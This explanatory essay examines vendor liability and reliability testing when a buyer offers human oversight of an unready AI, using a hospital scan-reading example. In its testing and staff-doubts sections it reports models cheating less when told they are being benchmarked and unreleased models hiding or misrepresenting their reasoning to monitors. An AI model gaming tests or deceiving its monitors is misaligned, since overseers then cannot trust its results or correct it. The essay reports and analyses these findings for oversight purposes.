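# Vendor liability when a buyer promises to take responsibility for AI that is not ready

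## What a buyer offers when it promises to take responsibility

A vendor that develops an AI system sometimes concludes from its own tests that the system is not reliable enough for the use a buyer has in mind. The buyer may want it anyway, and may offer to have people check its output and to accept responsibility if something goes wrong. The vendor then has to decide whether that offer is a reason to sell. The problem is older than AI. In the nineteenth century, a New York manufacturer sold a flawed wheel for a circular saw to a buyer who knew about the flaw. The wheel killed somebody else, and a court had to decide whether the manufacturer was liable.

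Suppose a hospital network wants a model to read 100,000 emergency scans a year, of which 5,000 show a dangerous finding, such as bleeding in the brain. The model misses 4% of the dangerous findings, or 200 a year, and for simplicity we assume it raises no false alarms. It therefore flags 4,800 scans and marks 95,200 as clear, 200 of them wrongly. It is right on 99.8% of all scans, which a hospital manager could reasonably find impressive. Because of the 200 missed patients, the vendor thinks the model is not ready to work alone, meaning that nobody has shown it to be reliable enough for this use, however well it performs elsewhere. The hospital replies that a doctor will review every scan marked clear, and that it will take responsibility.

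### What "responsibility" can mean

The hospital's phrase has at least three meanings, and it has probably not said which it intends.

One kind of responsibility is liability to the injured, the legal duty to compensate someone who has been harmed. If the model and the reviewing doctor both miss a bleed on a scan and the patient dies, a court may order the hospital, the vendor or both to pay the family.

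If the family sues the vendor and wins, the vendor pays and then asks the hospital to reimburse it. Whether the vendor gets the money back depends on its agreement with the hospital and on the rules for sharing a loss between wrongdoers. Once the family has been paid, the outcome of that dispute doesn't affect it.

Accountability means having to explain a decision to a board, a regulator or the public, and perhaps losing a job over it. "Responsible" has this sense in a US Department of Defense instruction on public affairs, which requires staff to use judgment and care with AI "while remaining responsible" for its use. That wording does not entitle a person harmed by the AI to compensation. One party also cannot transfer its accountability to another, as it can a debt. Even if the hospital's director answers for using the model, the vendor's managers will still have to answer for supplying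 it.

### Negligence, strict liability and defects

A person who sues a manufacturer over an injury usually makes one of two kinds of claim. One is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. The injured person has to prove the carelessness, which can be very hard from outside the factory. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, a 1944 California case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and her lawyers conceded that they could not show any specific careless act. They asked the court to infer carelessness from the accident itself, which courts allow only if the maker had exclusive control of the object and such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence.

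Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements, endorsed it for products in 1965, and most states adopted the rule. A seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product owes compensation even if it "has exercised all possible care" and even if the injured person never bought anything from it, according to the text in CALI's law-school textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

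The injured person must still show a defect, and show that it caused the harm. A driver can plough into a shop in a car that works perfectly, and, as Open Casebook points out with just such a crash, people can suffer injury from products that operate exactly as they should. The Institute's later Restatement of 1998, which according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* supersedes the 1965 rule, sorts defects into three kinds:

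- A manufacturing defect is a departure of one unit from its intended design, whatever care the maker took.
- A design defect is a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, where leaving out the alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Every unit has it.
- A warning defect is a foreseeable danger that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced, where leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

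If a court treats the hospital's model as a product, a manufacturing defect is the least likely kind of defect, because it would require something like a corrupted copy on one hospital's servers. The 4% miss rate is present in every copy, so an injured patient would have to argue that the design was defective. The patient might argue that the vendor could have set the model to flag doubtful scans, which would cause some false alarms, or built the software so that no scan counts as clear until a doctor signs it off. A claim about warnings would depend on whether the vendor told the hospital about the 200 misses.

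Only the definition of a manufacturing defect disregards how careful the maker was. The other two depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, which brings them close to negligence, so "strict" liability for a flaw in a model's design may be less strict than the name suggests. States also differ. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) explains that in Minnesota an injured person need not prove a feasible alternative design to start a design claim.

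### The forms the promise takes

In a contract, "we will take responsibility" has to become a more definite term. Often the vendor drafts that term and the buyer only signs it.

Disclaimers, which deny or limit a vendor's liability, usually work this way. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, the AI company Anthropic supplies its services and their outputs "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate or fit for a particular purpose. Except for indemnities, each side's liability to the other is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 set a similar cap but lifted it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Its clause on beta services, which is closer to the hospital's situation, offers them on a "use at your own risk" basis. The customer accepts that they may be less reliable than finished services, and OpenAI takes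 no liability for them.

An indemnity goes further, because the buyer promises to reimburse the vendor for what it has to pay someone else. The standard versions are narrower than a buyer's general assurance might suggest. Anthropic's customers indemnify it against third-party claims related to the data they put in, or to use that breaks its policies. If the model misreads a patient's scan, the patient's claim is about the output of a permitted use. The clause might still cover the claim because the scan was an input, but the hospital's lawyer could dispute that. OpenAI's customers cover claims related to "Customer Content", which in OpenAI's *Business Terms* includes both input and output, so the wording is better for the vendor. The indemnity Anthropic receives also doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct or violation of law. Courts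 limit both disclaimers and indemnities, whatever their wording.

The hospital's offer of a reviewing doctor is an oversight pledge, meaning a promise that people will review, approve or be able to stop what the system does. Unlike an indemnity, it concerns conduct rather than money, and a buyer can give either without the other. Standard terms require little oversight. Anthropic's customers have to judge where human review is appropriate, and OpenAI's have to evaluate outputs "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". A customer could comply with either term and review almost nothing, if it judged that almost nothing needed review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* requires a person to be part of the process in legal, financial and employment uses whose output goes to consumers, but not in dealings between businesses. The hospital's pledge is more specific than any of these terms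 because it commits a doctor to review every scan marked clear, so the vendor can check whether the hospital keeps it.

In an end-use assurance, the buyer states in writing what it will use the product for and who will use it. The hospital might state that only its emergency departments will run the model, and only on adults. The assurance is worth more if the vendor can check it. Anthropic's customers, for instance, must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of the service.

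Under a clause allowing any lawful use, the vendor gives up its own restrictions, and the law becomes the only limit on how the buyer uses the AI. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials in a memo of 9 January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). The Secretary of War wrote in the memo that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers and users intend. According to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, the clause shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. It may well do so within the contract, but the memo does not offer to reimburse vendors or compensate anyone. Terms of this sort were part of a dispute between the department and Anthropic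 that had reached a federal court by March 2026, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

### The person who did not sign

Each of these terms binds only the vendor and the buyer. Patients on the scanner table, pedestrians in front of a self-driving car and civilians near a military target have not agreed to them, so they keep their own rights. The U.S. Supreme Court stated the general rule in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), an arbitration case, when it wrote that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". An employee of a restaurant chain had agreed to take disputes to arbitration, and the Court held that this did not stop a federal agency, which had not agreed to arbitrate, from suing the chain on the employee's behalf. By the same reasoning, a hospital can give up its own right to sue the vendor but not the patient's.

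For a long time the patient would have had no such right. Under the doctrine of privity, only the person who had bought from a maker could sue it for carelessness. The leading case was *Winterbottom v. Wright*, decided in England in 1842, in which the driver of a mail coach sued the contractor who had agreed to keep the coach in repair. The driver lost because the contractor's agreement was with the postmaster-general. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, feared that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and even "any person passing along the road".

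In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), New York's highest court applied the doctrine to a bargain very like the hospital's. As Judge Hunt set out the facts, the makers of a wheel pointed out its defects to a buyer, who fully understood them. The wheel ran for five years, then flew apart and killed a neighbour who was using it. A jury found the makers negligent, but Hunt held that they owed the dead man's family nothing, because an iron wheel was not dangerous in itself, unlike poison or gunpowder, and a death was not the expected result of selling it. There was evidence that the neighbour knew of the defects and had no permission to use the machine, but Hunt said the makers would have won without that evidence.

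The same court abandoned the privity rule for dangerous products in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (Cardozo, 1916). Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. A wheel with spokes of bad wood crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw MacPherson out. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier and had not inspected it. Cardozo held that a manufacturer must take care, "irrespective of contract", when a product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if made negligently and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests. The danger has to be probable, since almost anything is dangerous in some possible use. Buick's argument would have limited protection to the dealer, who was the one person almost certain not to use the car.

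*MacPherson* is a negligence case, and the plaintiff still had to show that Buick had been careless. *The Myths of MacPherson*, by Goldberg and Zipursky, rejects the popular views that the case created a duty of care to the whole world or an early form of strict liability. Cardozo also did not overrule *Loop*. He described its buyer as one who wanted a cheap article and "was ready to assume the risk", and he distinguished the case because its wheel had lasted five years, so the danger could hardly have been imminent.

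A vendor could use both points to argue that the hospital, like the buyer of the saw wheel, knew about the flaw and accepted it, and that a doctor's review of each cleared scan is the kind of new test that relieves a maker of liability. The first argument looks weak because the vendor's own estimate is 200 missed findings in the first year, whereas the saw wheel ran safely for five years. The second is better. In an earlier case about an exploding boiler, Cardozo thought it relevant that the maker knew its own test was not the final one. But this argument can help the vendor only if the doctor's review really works as a test.

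New York's highest court extended strict liability to bystanders in 1973, after courts in California, Michigan and several other states had done so. Christino Paglia was driving a four-month-old Chrysler when, on the evidence the jury accepted, the steering locked and the car crossed into the path of Frank and Marcia Codling. The jury found that the car was unfit for its purpose but that Chrysler had not been negligent. Jones (1973), in *Codling v Paglia*, still held Chrysler liable to the Codlings, roughly the outcome Lord Abinger had feared. He reasoned that bystanders have no chance to choose the maker or spot the defect, while the maker can improve the product and spread the cost of injuries through its price. A patient is in much the same position as the Codlings, but the hospital differs from Paglia because it knows about the misses and says it can catch them. Under the wording of Jones's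 rule, though, failing to notice the defect counts against an injured person only if that person was using the product.

*Codling* also shows that a company can be liable for an accident without having to reimburse someone else who paid the victims. Paglia had settled with the Codlings for $100,000 before the jury's verdict, and asked Chrysler to repay him. Chrysler was liable for the same accident, but Paglia got nothing because he had settled voluntarily and the court would not reopen the settlement under later rules for sharing losses.

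In the two New York jury cases, who had to pay did not depend on who was at fault. The makers of the saw wheel paid nothing although they had been negligent, and Chrysler owed the Codlings $250,000, on top of what Paglia had paid, without having been negligent. For the hospital's vendor, an indemnity may largely settle who pays after harm, but it doesn't settle whether the sale is lawful. If the law requires a safety approval or an export licence, a public authority grants it and the buyer cannot waive it. Even if the sale is legal and the hospital would repay every dollar, the vendor also has to ask whether it ought to sell, given what it knows about the 200 patients.

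## Find out whether the system is reliable enough for the use

The vendor in the hospital example already knows that its model misses 4% of dangerous findings. To make a reliability judgment, which is its own conclusion about whether the system is fit for a use, the vendor also has to decide which use the 4% figure applies to, which failure it measures and how much failure is tolerable.

### The use, the failure and the tolerable rate

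The description of the use should be more specific than "reading scans". It could be "reading head scans of adults, taken on this hospital's scanners in its emergency departments, with nobody rechecking scans the model marks as clear". The hospital has promised that a doctor will recheck those scans, but the vendor should still measure the model alone first. Otherwise it can't tell how many errors the doctor would have to catch.

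The failure that matters here is a missed dangerous finding. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often that happens, since a model that marked every scan as clear would be right 95% of the time and miss all 5,000 patients. Failures also differ in how much harm they do, and an average over all of them hides the few worst. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a common pattern in which most failures of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps) are benign and a few are catastrophic.

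Statistics can't determine what rate is tolerable, so the vendor has to decide. Suppose it settles on 0.5%, or 25 missed patients a year instead of 200. It should choose that figure before testing, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever rate the model achieved.

The test cases have to resemble the real ones, and the answer key has to be right. For a set of scans, doctors write the key, and they also miss things. If the doctors and the model both overlook a bleed, the test marks the model's answer as correct. Luck can affect the result even when the test is designed carefully. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, decisions about whether to deploy an agent can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of easy and hard ones, and the judge who marks the answers.

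### Capability and reliability

A system is capable of a task if it can do the task, and reliable if it does so every time. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, which is enough for a sales demonstration. The chance that it succeeds all five times is only 59%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured the two things separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They gave 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. (The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.) Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made the software tools fail at random, changed the format of the data,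 and asked the models how confident they were in their results.

The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds gets 1, and so does one that always fails, because the score is designed to exclude capability. An agent that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that succeeds 80% of the time gets only 0.36.

Accuracy rose a good deal over the two years of releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study covered only two sets of tasks, and the companies have since released stronger models than any it included. It is good evidence that a more capable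 model need not be much more reliable, but weaker evidence of how unreliable the newest models are.

Consistency matters to the hospital because it determines whether running each scan twice would help. Suppose the model has a 4% miss rate. If the misses are random from one run to the next, the hospital could flag a scan when either run does, which would cut 200 misses a year to about 8. But if the model misses the same 200 scans every time, a second run catches none of them. The vendor's accuracy figure is the same in both cases, so the vendor has to repeat the test to tell them apart.

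The hospital could also use the model's stated confidence to choose which scans to send to a doctor first, if that confidence were lower on the scans the model gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish this from calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the most recent models were worse than their predecessors.

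Leading models also differ greatly in how often they answer when they should decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model did not get right where it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. A few weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

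The two Google models show why a vendor should look at more than accuracy. Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%, but Carbon also gives more wrong answers, roughly 5 in every 100 questions compared with about 2 for Argon. A student revising for a quiz would want Carbon, but someone who will act on each answer without checking it might prefer Argon. Neither figure measures performance on head scans, so the vendor needs its own test for those.

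### The rule of three

Suppose the vendor improves its model and wants to show that it now misses fewer than 0.5% of dangerous findings. The vendor runs the new version on scans that each show a dangerous finding, and the model misses none. How many scans does the vendor need to test to show this?

If the true miss rate is p, the model gets any one scan right with probability 1 − p, and gets n independent scans right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high miss rate makes such a clean run unlikely. The vendor can therefore find the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and treat that as an upper limit:

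(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons for any series of more than 30 cases. At the time, some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications can be 95% confident only that the complication rate is below about 3%.

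For a limit of 0.5%, n has to be about 600. One emergency scan in 20 shows a dangerous finding, so the vendor would need about 12,000 emergency scans to collect 600 that show one, which is a little over six weeks of the hospital's work. The vendor could also use known cases from the archive, provided they are as hard to read as current ones.

The test is hard to pass, even for a good model. The old version, with its 4% miss rate, would miss about 24 of the 600 on average. A model that misses one finding in 1,000, five times better than the target, has only a 55% chance of missing none. One miss raises the upper limit to about 0.8%, and the vendor would then need about 950 scans in total, with no further miss, to bring it back to 0.5%.

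Testing alone soon becomes impractical for rarer failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error. A vendor whose system could kill many people at once faces a similar problem, so it has to rely partly on analysing how the system might fail and on limiting the damage when it does.

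The 3/n limit is also easy to misuse as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such a cautious figure in later calculations can backfire. A hospital might have an older model that missed 15 of 5,000 dangerous scans (0.3%) and a new one that missed none of 600. If it used the new model's upper limit of 0.5% as the expected miss rate, it would keep the older model, although the new one may well be safer. The three statisticians prefer to combine the test result with whatever else is known about the likely rate, and would rather be "candid" than "conservative" about it.

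### What breaks the inference

The rule requires independent cases and a constant probability of failure (O'Reilly, *Statistics for Business*). Real deployments often violate both conditions.

The probability changes when the conditions do. If the hospital buys a different scanner or starts using the model on children, or if the model is updated, the 600 clean scans are evidence only about how the model performed under the old conditions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their tests over time, to find out whether reliability has slipped as conditions move away from those of the original tests.

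Even in the laboratory, the test scans may not be independent. If the 600 scans come from 100 patients with six scans each, they are closer to 100 trials than to 600, because a bleed that is easy to see on one image is usually easy to see on the next. With no misses in 100 trials, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3%. Misses can also be concentrated in one type of bleed. If 60 of the 600 scans show very small bleeds, detecting all 60 only rules out a miss rate above 5% for those bleeds, which is ten times the target. A hospital that sees many small bleeds could therefore have far more misses than the vendor's overall figure suggests. Adding more hospitals doesn't average this out, because every copy of the model has the same weakness.

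A vendor can also make the test result unreliable by testing many versions and shipping whichever one passes. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes the 600-scan test 5% of the time. If the vendor tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The vendor can avoid this by keeping a fresh set of scans for the final version and using it only once.

General-purpose models may also pick up signs that they are being tested and behave differently. In a November 2026 forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described an environment built to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous version (57% and 53%). The results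 come from a couple of days' work with one rather obvious trap, and peralice calls them very tentative.

Tests can also make a system look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description moved the results substantially in one direction, and an incorrect one moved them in the other. So a vendor can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount, because it may not know which way the bias goes.

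A vendor can add evidence from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each method falls short. A model that only reads scans probably has little opportunity to distinguish a test from ordinary work. Its vendor could still run it on live cases for a few months without showing doctors its output, leave every decision to them as before, and compare the results.

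All of this arithmetic holds only if cases arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses them. If one input in a million makes a security system fail, someone who finds that input can use it every time. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements, so even a very good score on their scale wouldn't show that a system is ready for a military or policing use in which people will try to fool it.

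### What the vendor knew, and what it should have known

A vendor that tests this carefully ends up with a written record of what is wrong with its product, and a court may one day read it. In a US negligence claim for failure to warn, the maker owes no duty unless it knew of the danger or should have known. *The Manufacturer's Duty to Warn of Dangers Involved in Use*, a law review article from the 1960s, explains how courts apply the second part. They credit the manufacturer with the knowledge of an expert, and they expect it to keep up with scientific discoveries about its type of product. (Export law has its own standard of knowledge, which in the US includes awareness of a high probability.)

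In one case in the article, a woman sprayed her driveway with a weed killer containing arsenic, rinsed out the tank and poured the rinse water on the grass. Some days later she sunbathed there, and the residue poisoned her through her skin. The court held the manufacturer liable because it had given no advice about disposing of the liquid. An expert in arsenic compounds would have known that the danger outlasted the spraying, whether or not anyone at the company had thought about it.

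For an AI vendor, an expert's knowledge would plausibly include published research on inconsistent agents and on models that behave differently in tests. That knowledge would also grow after the sale. In several cases in *The Manufacturer's Duty to Warn of Dangers Involved in Use*, manufacturers learned of a hidden danger from injuries to other users, and courts required them to warn about dangers they discovered later. If one hospital reports a cluster of missed bleeds, the vendor may therefore have to warn the other hospitals.

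Actual knowledge is easier to prove when the vendor has written it down. In a US lawsuit, the injured patient's lawyers can demand relevant internal documents, including test results and messages about them. The hearsay rule doesn't exclude a company's own statements when its opponent offers them as evidence. Public documents are even easier to get. They include system cards, in which AI companies report how they tested a model and what they found; usage policies that prohibit particular applications; and announcements, such as Anthropic's statement in early 2026 that the leading models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

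The more specific a document is, the more it helps the patient. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported OpenAI's view that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That quote could help a lawyer persuade a jury, but it doesn't show that a given product was defective. An internal memo saying that the scan model misses 4% of bleeds and is not ready to work alone comes much closer to showing a defect.

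Such a memo can also help the patient claim punitive damages, which are meant to punish the vendor and come on top of compensation for the harm. Courts generally reserve them for conduct such as malice or a conscious disregard for the safety of others. The best-known product case is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, which a California appeal court decided in 1981. A Ford Pinto stalled on a motorway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver and severely burned a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable in such collisions. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, the trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award. A vendor that sells a scan-reading model for unsupervised use, despite its own finding that the model isn't ready for it, could be compared to Ford. It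 would have a stronger defence if it sold the model only for use with a doctor's review and had good reason to rely on that review.

All this seems to penalise companies for being candid. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes the results gives future opponents in court evidence against it, while a rival that tests nothing has no incriminating files. Lawyers might reasonably advise the first company to write less down.

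A vendor that records its system's problems is at some legal disadvantage to a rival that didn't look for them. The rival can still owe compensation, because it is liable for what an expert would have known. But its opponents have to hire experts to establish what it should have found out, which is slower and less certain than reading out a memo, and punitive damages are harder to win against a company that really didn't know. However, a deliberate decision not to test a dangerous product can itself look like conscious disregard, and records can help a careful vendor show that it looked for the problem, told the buyer and restricted the use. On balance, most of the extra risk comes from selling despite the recorded problems, so a vendor that intends to act on its findings has much less reason to fear writing them down.

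### When the vendor's own staff have doubts

What a company knows about its system's reliability is rarely as clear as a memo that states a miss rate. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

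An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous and disagree about the remedy, but there are many of them, and neither company denied in its published answer that the doubts exist. The article itself would be weak evidence in a lawsuit. The messages and test logs behind it would be much stronger evidence, but it would matter who had read them. California, for example, allows punitive damages against a company for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved, for instance by authorising or approving it. Doubts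 that a chief executive read and overruled would count for more than doubts shared only in a research team's chat channel.

The employees also doubt that anyone can control these models in general, which is a broader concern than a hospital or ministry's question of how often a system will fail at one job. A model that nobody should release to the public might still be acceptable for a narrow task under close supervision. According to Mills, some people see a solution of this kind, in which the companies keep their strongest models in-house and sell products built on them. But a vendor whose staff think a model may deceive its monitors has a particular reason to be careful with a buyer who offers to do the monitoring.

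## Test whether the promised human oversight can catch the errors

The hospital has promised that a doctor will review every scan the model marks as clear. The vendor should treat that doctor as it would any other safety component, such as a smoke detector, and ask how often it works. The number it needs is the catch rate, the share of the model's misses that the reviewers find:

remaining misses = system misses × (1 − catch rate)

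If the reviewers catch 90% of the 200 missed findings, 20 patients a year still go home with a dangerous condition. If they catch 30%, 140 do. The vendor in our example decided it could tolerate 25, so the review has to catch at least 175 of the 200, or 87.5%. Below that, the model and the doctor together are still not ready, even if the hospital keeps its promise.

A doctor's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to the catch rate. A doctor who finds 95% of all bleeds may find a much smaller share of those the model missed, because a faint bleed is hard for both of them to see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from law, psychology, computer science and other fields, says oversight also depends on whether the available interventions work. Under this framework, a review would not count as effective oversight if it found the bleed after the patient had left and couldn't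 be reached.

### One minute a scan

If the hospital gives the job to one full-time doctor, who has about 1,700 working hours a year for it, the doctor will have roughly one minute for each of the 95,200 scans. Only about 1 in 476 of those scans contains a dangerous finding, so the doctor would see one every eight or nine hours of reviewing. A doctor who approved every scan without looking would be right 99.8% of the time.

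People are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention fades the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call vigilance loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common arrangements: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. It links vigilance loss to monitoring in particular. The hospital's offer formally puts a doctor in the loop, but approving a scan a minute, when nearly all of them are fine, is much like monitoring.

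A better model can make this worse. Suppose the vendor cuts the model's miss rate from 4% to 1%, so that it misses 50 findings a year. The reviewer then sees one miss in about every 1,900 scans. If that lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 90% to 50%, 25 misses remain, compared with 20 before the improvement. These catch rates are invented to show why the vendor can't assume an old catch rate holds for a new version.

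The hospital could allow more time for each scan. Five minutes a scan would take about 7,900 hours, the work of between four and five full-time doctors, which may defeat the purpose of buying the model. The hospital could also have doctors review only the doubtful cases, if the model can identify them. How much work that saves varies, even between systems with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A vendor should therefore report how much review its system needs along with its accuracy.

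### What wrong advice does to doctors

The formula is harder to use because the doctor reads each scan knowing that the model has marked it clear, which can influence the reading. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Several experiments have measured it in doctors by showing them wrong advice.

The study closest to the hospital's case is a pilot from the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026 and summarised in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten professional readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) looked at test cases without AI, then six weeks later read with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers without the tool and 39% with it. Eye tracking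 showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less intently when they used the tool.

For the hospital, a catch rate of 71% would leave 58 missed findings a year, and a rate of 39% would leave 122. Neither meets the vendor's limit. The study is too small to establish the size of the effect, and all the readers worked first without AI and then with it, so something other than the tool might have changed between the two rounds. Its cases were also unlike ordinary work, since 40 of the 60 showed cancer. But if readers relax when the tool finds nothing, they would probably relax more in a job where that result is almost always right.

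An earlier study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), found a similar pattern. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that were part of the experiment. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

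Training people to be critical of AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course made the errors less harmful.

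A vendor might hope to solve the problem by having the model show its evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology doctors and a program that cites medical sources for its answers. Each doctor answered a question alone, saw the program's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could then change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

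The danger lay in cases where the doctor had been right and the program was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 such cases when no citation seemed to support the program's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is very large. Other forms of explanation have also disappointed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

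### How often people approve what an AI agent does

AI agents that write and run software provide much larger samples. Many ask their user for permission before each risky step, which is a small-scale version of the buyer's promise to oversee the AI. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than frequent permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem "approval fatigue".

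Anthropic also ran an experiment that a vendor could copy. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic changed only the displayed text, so approving the command did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated checker stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

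The checker missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. If a company had used people as a backup to the checker, they would have caught about 5% of the errors that got past it, well below the 13.6% they caught overall. The vendor's formula requires the 5% figure, which a general test of the reviewers would not have revealed.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing permission requests with its own checker, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a practice environment where nothing of their own was at risk. Even so, the sample was large and the errors were obvious. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

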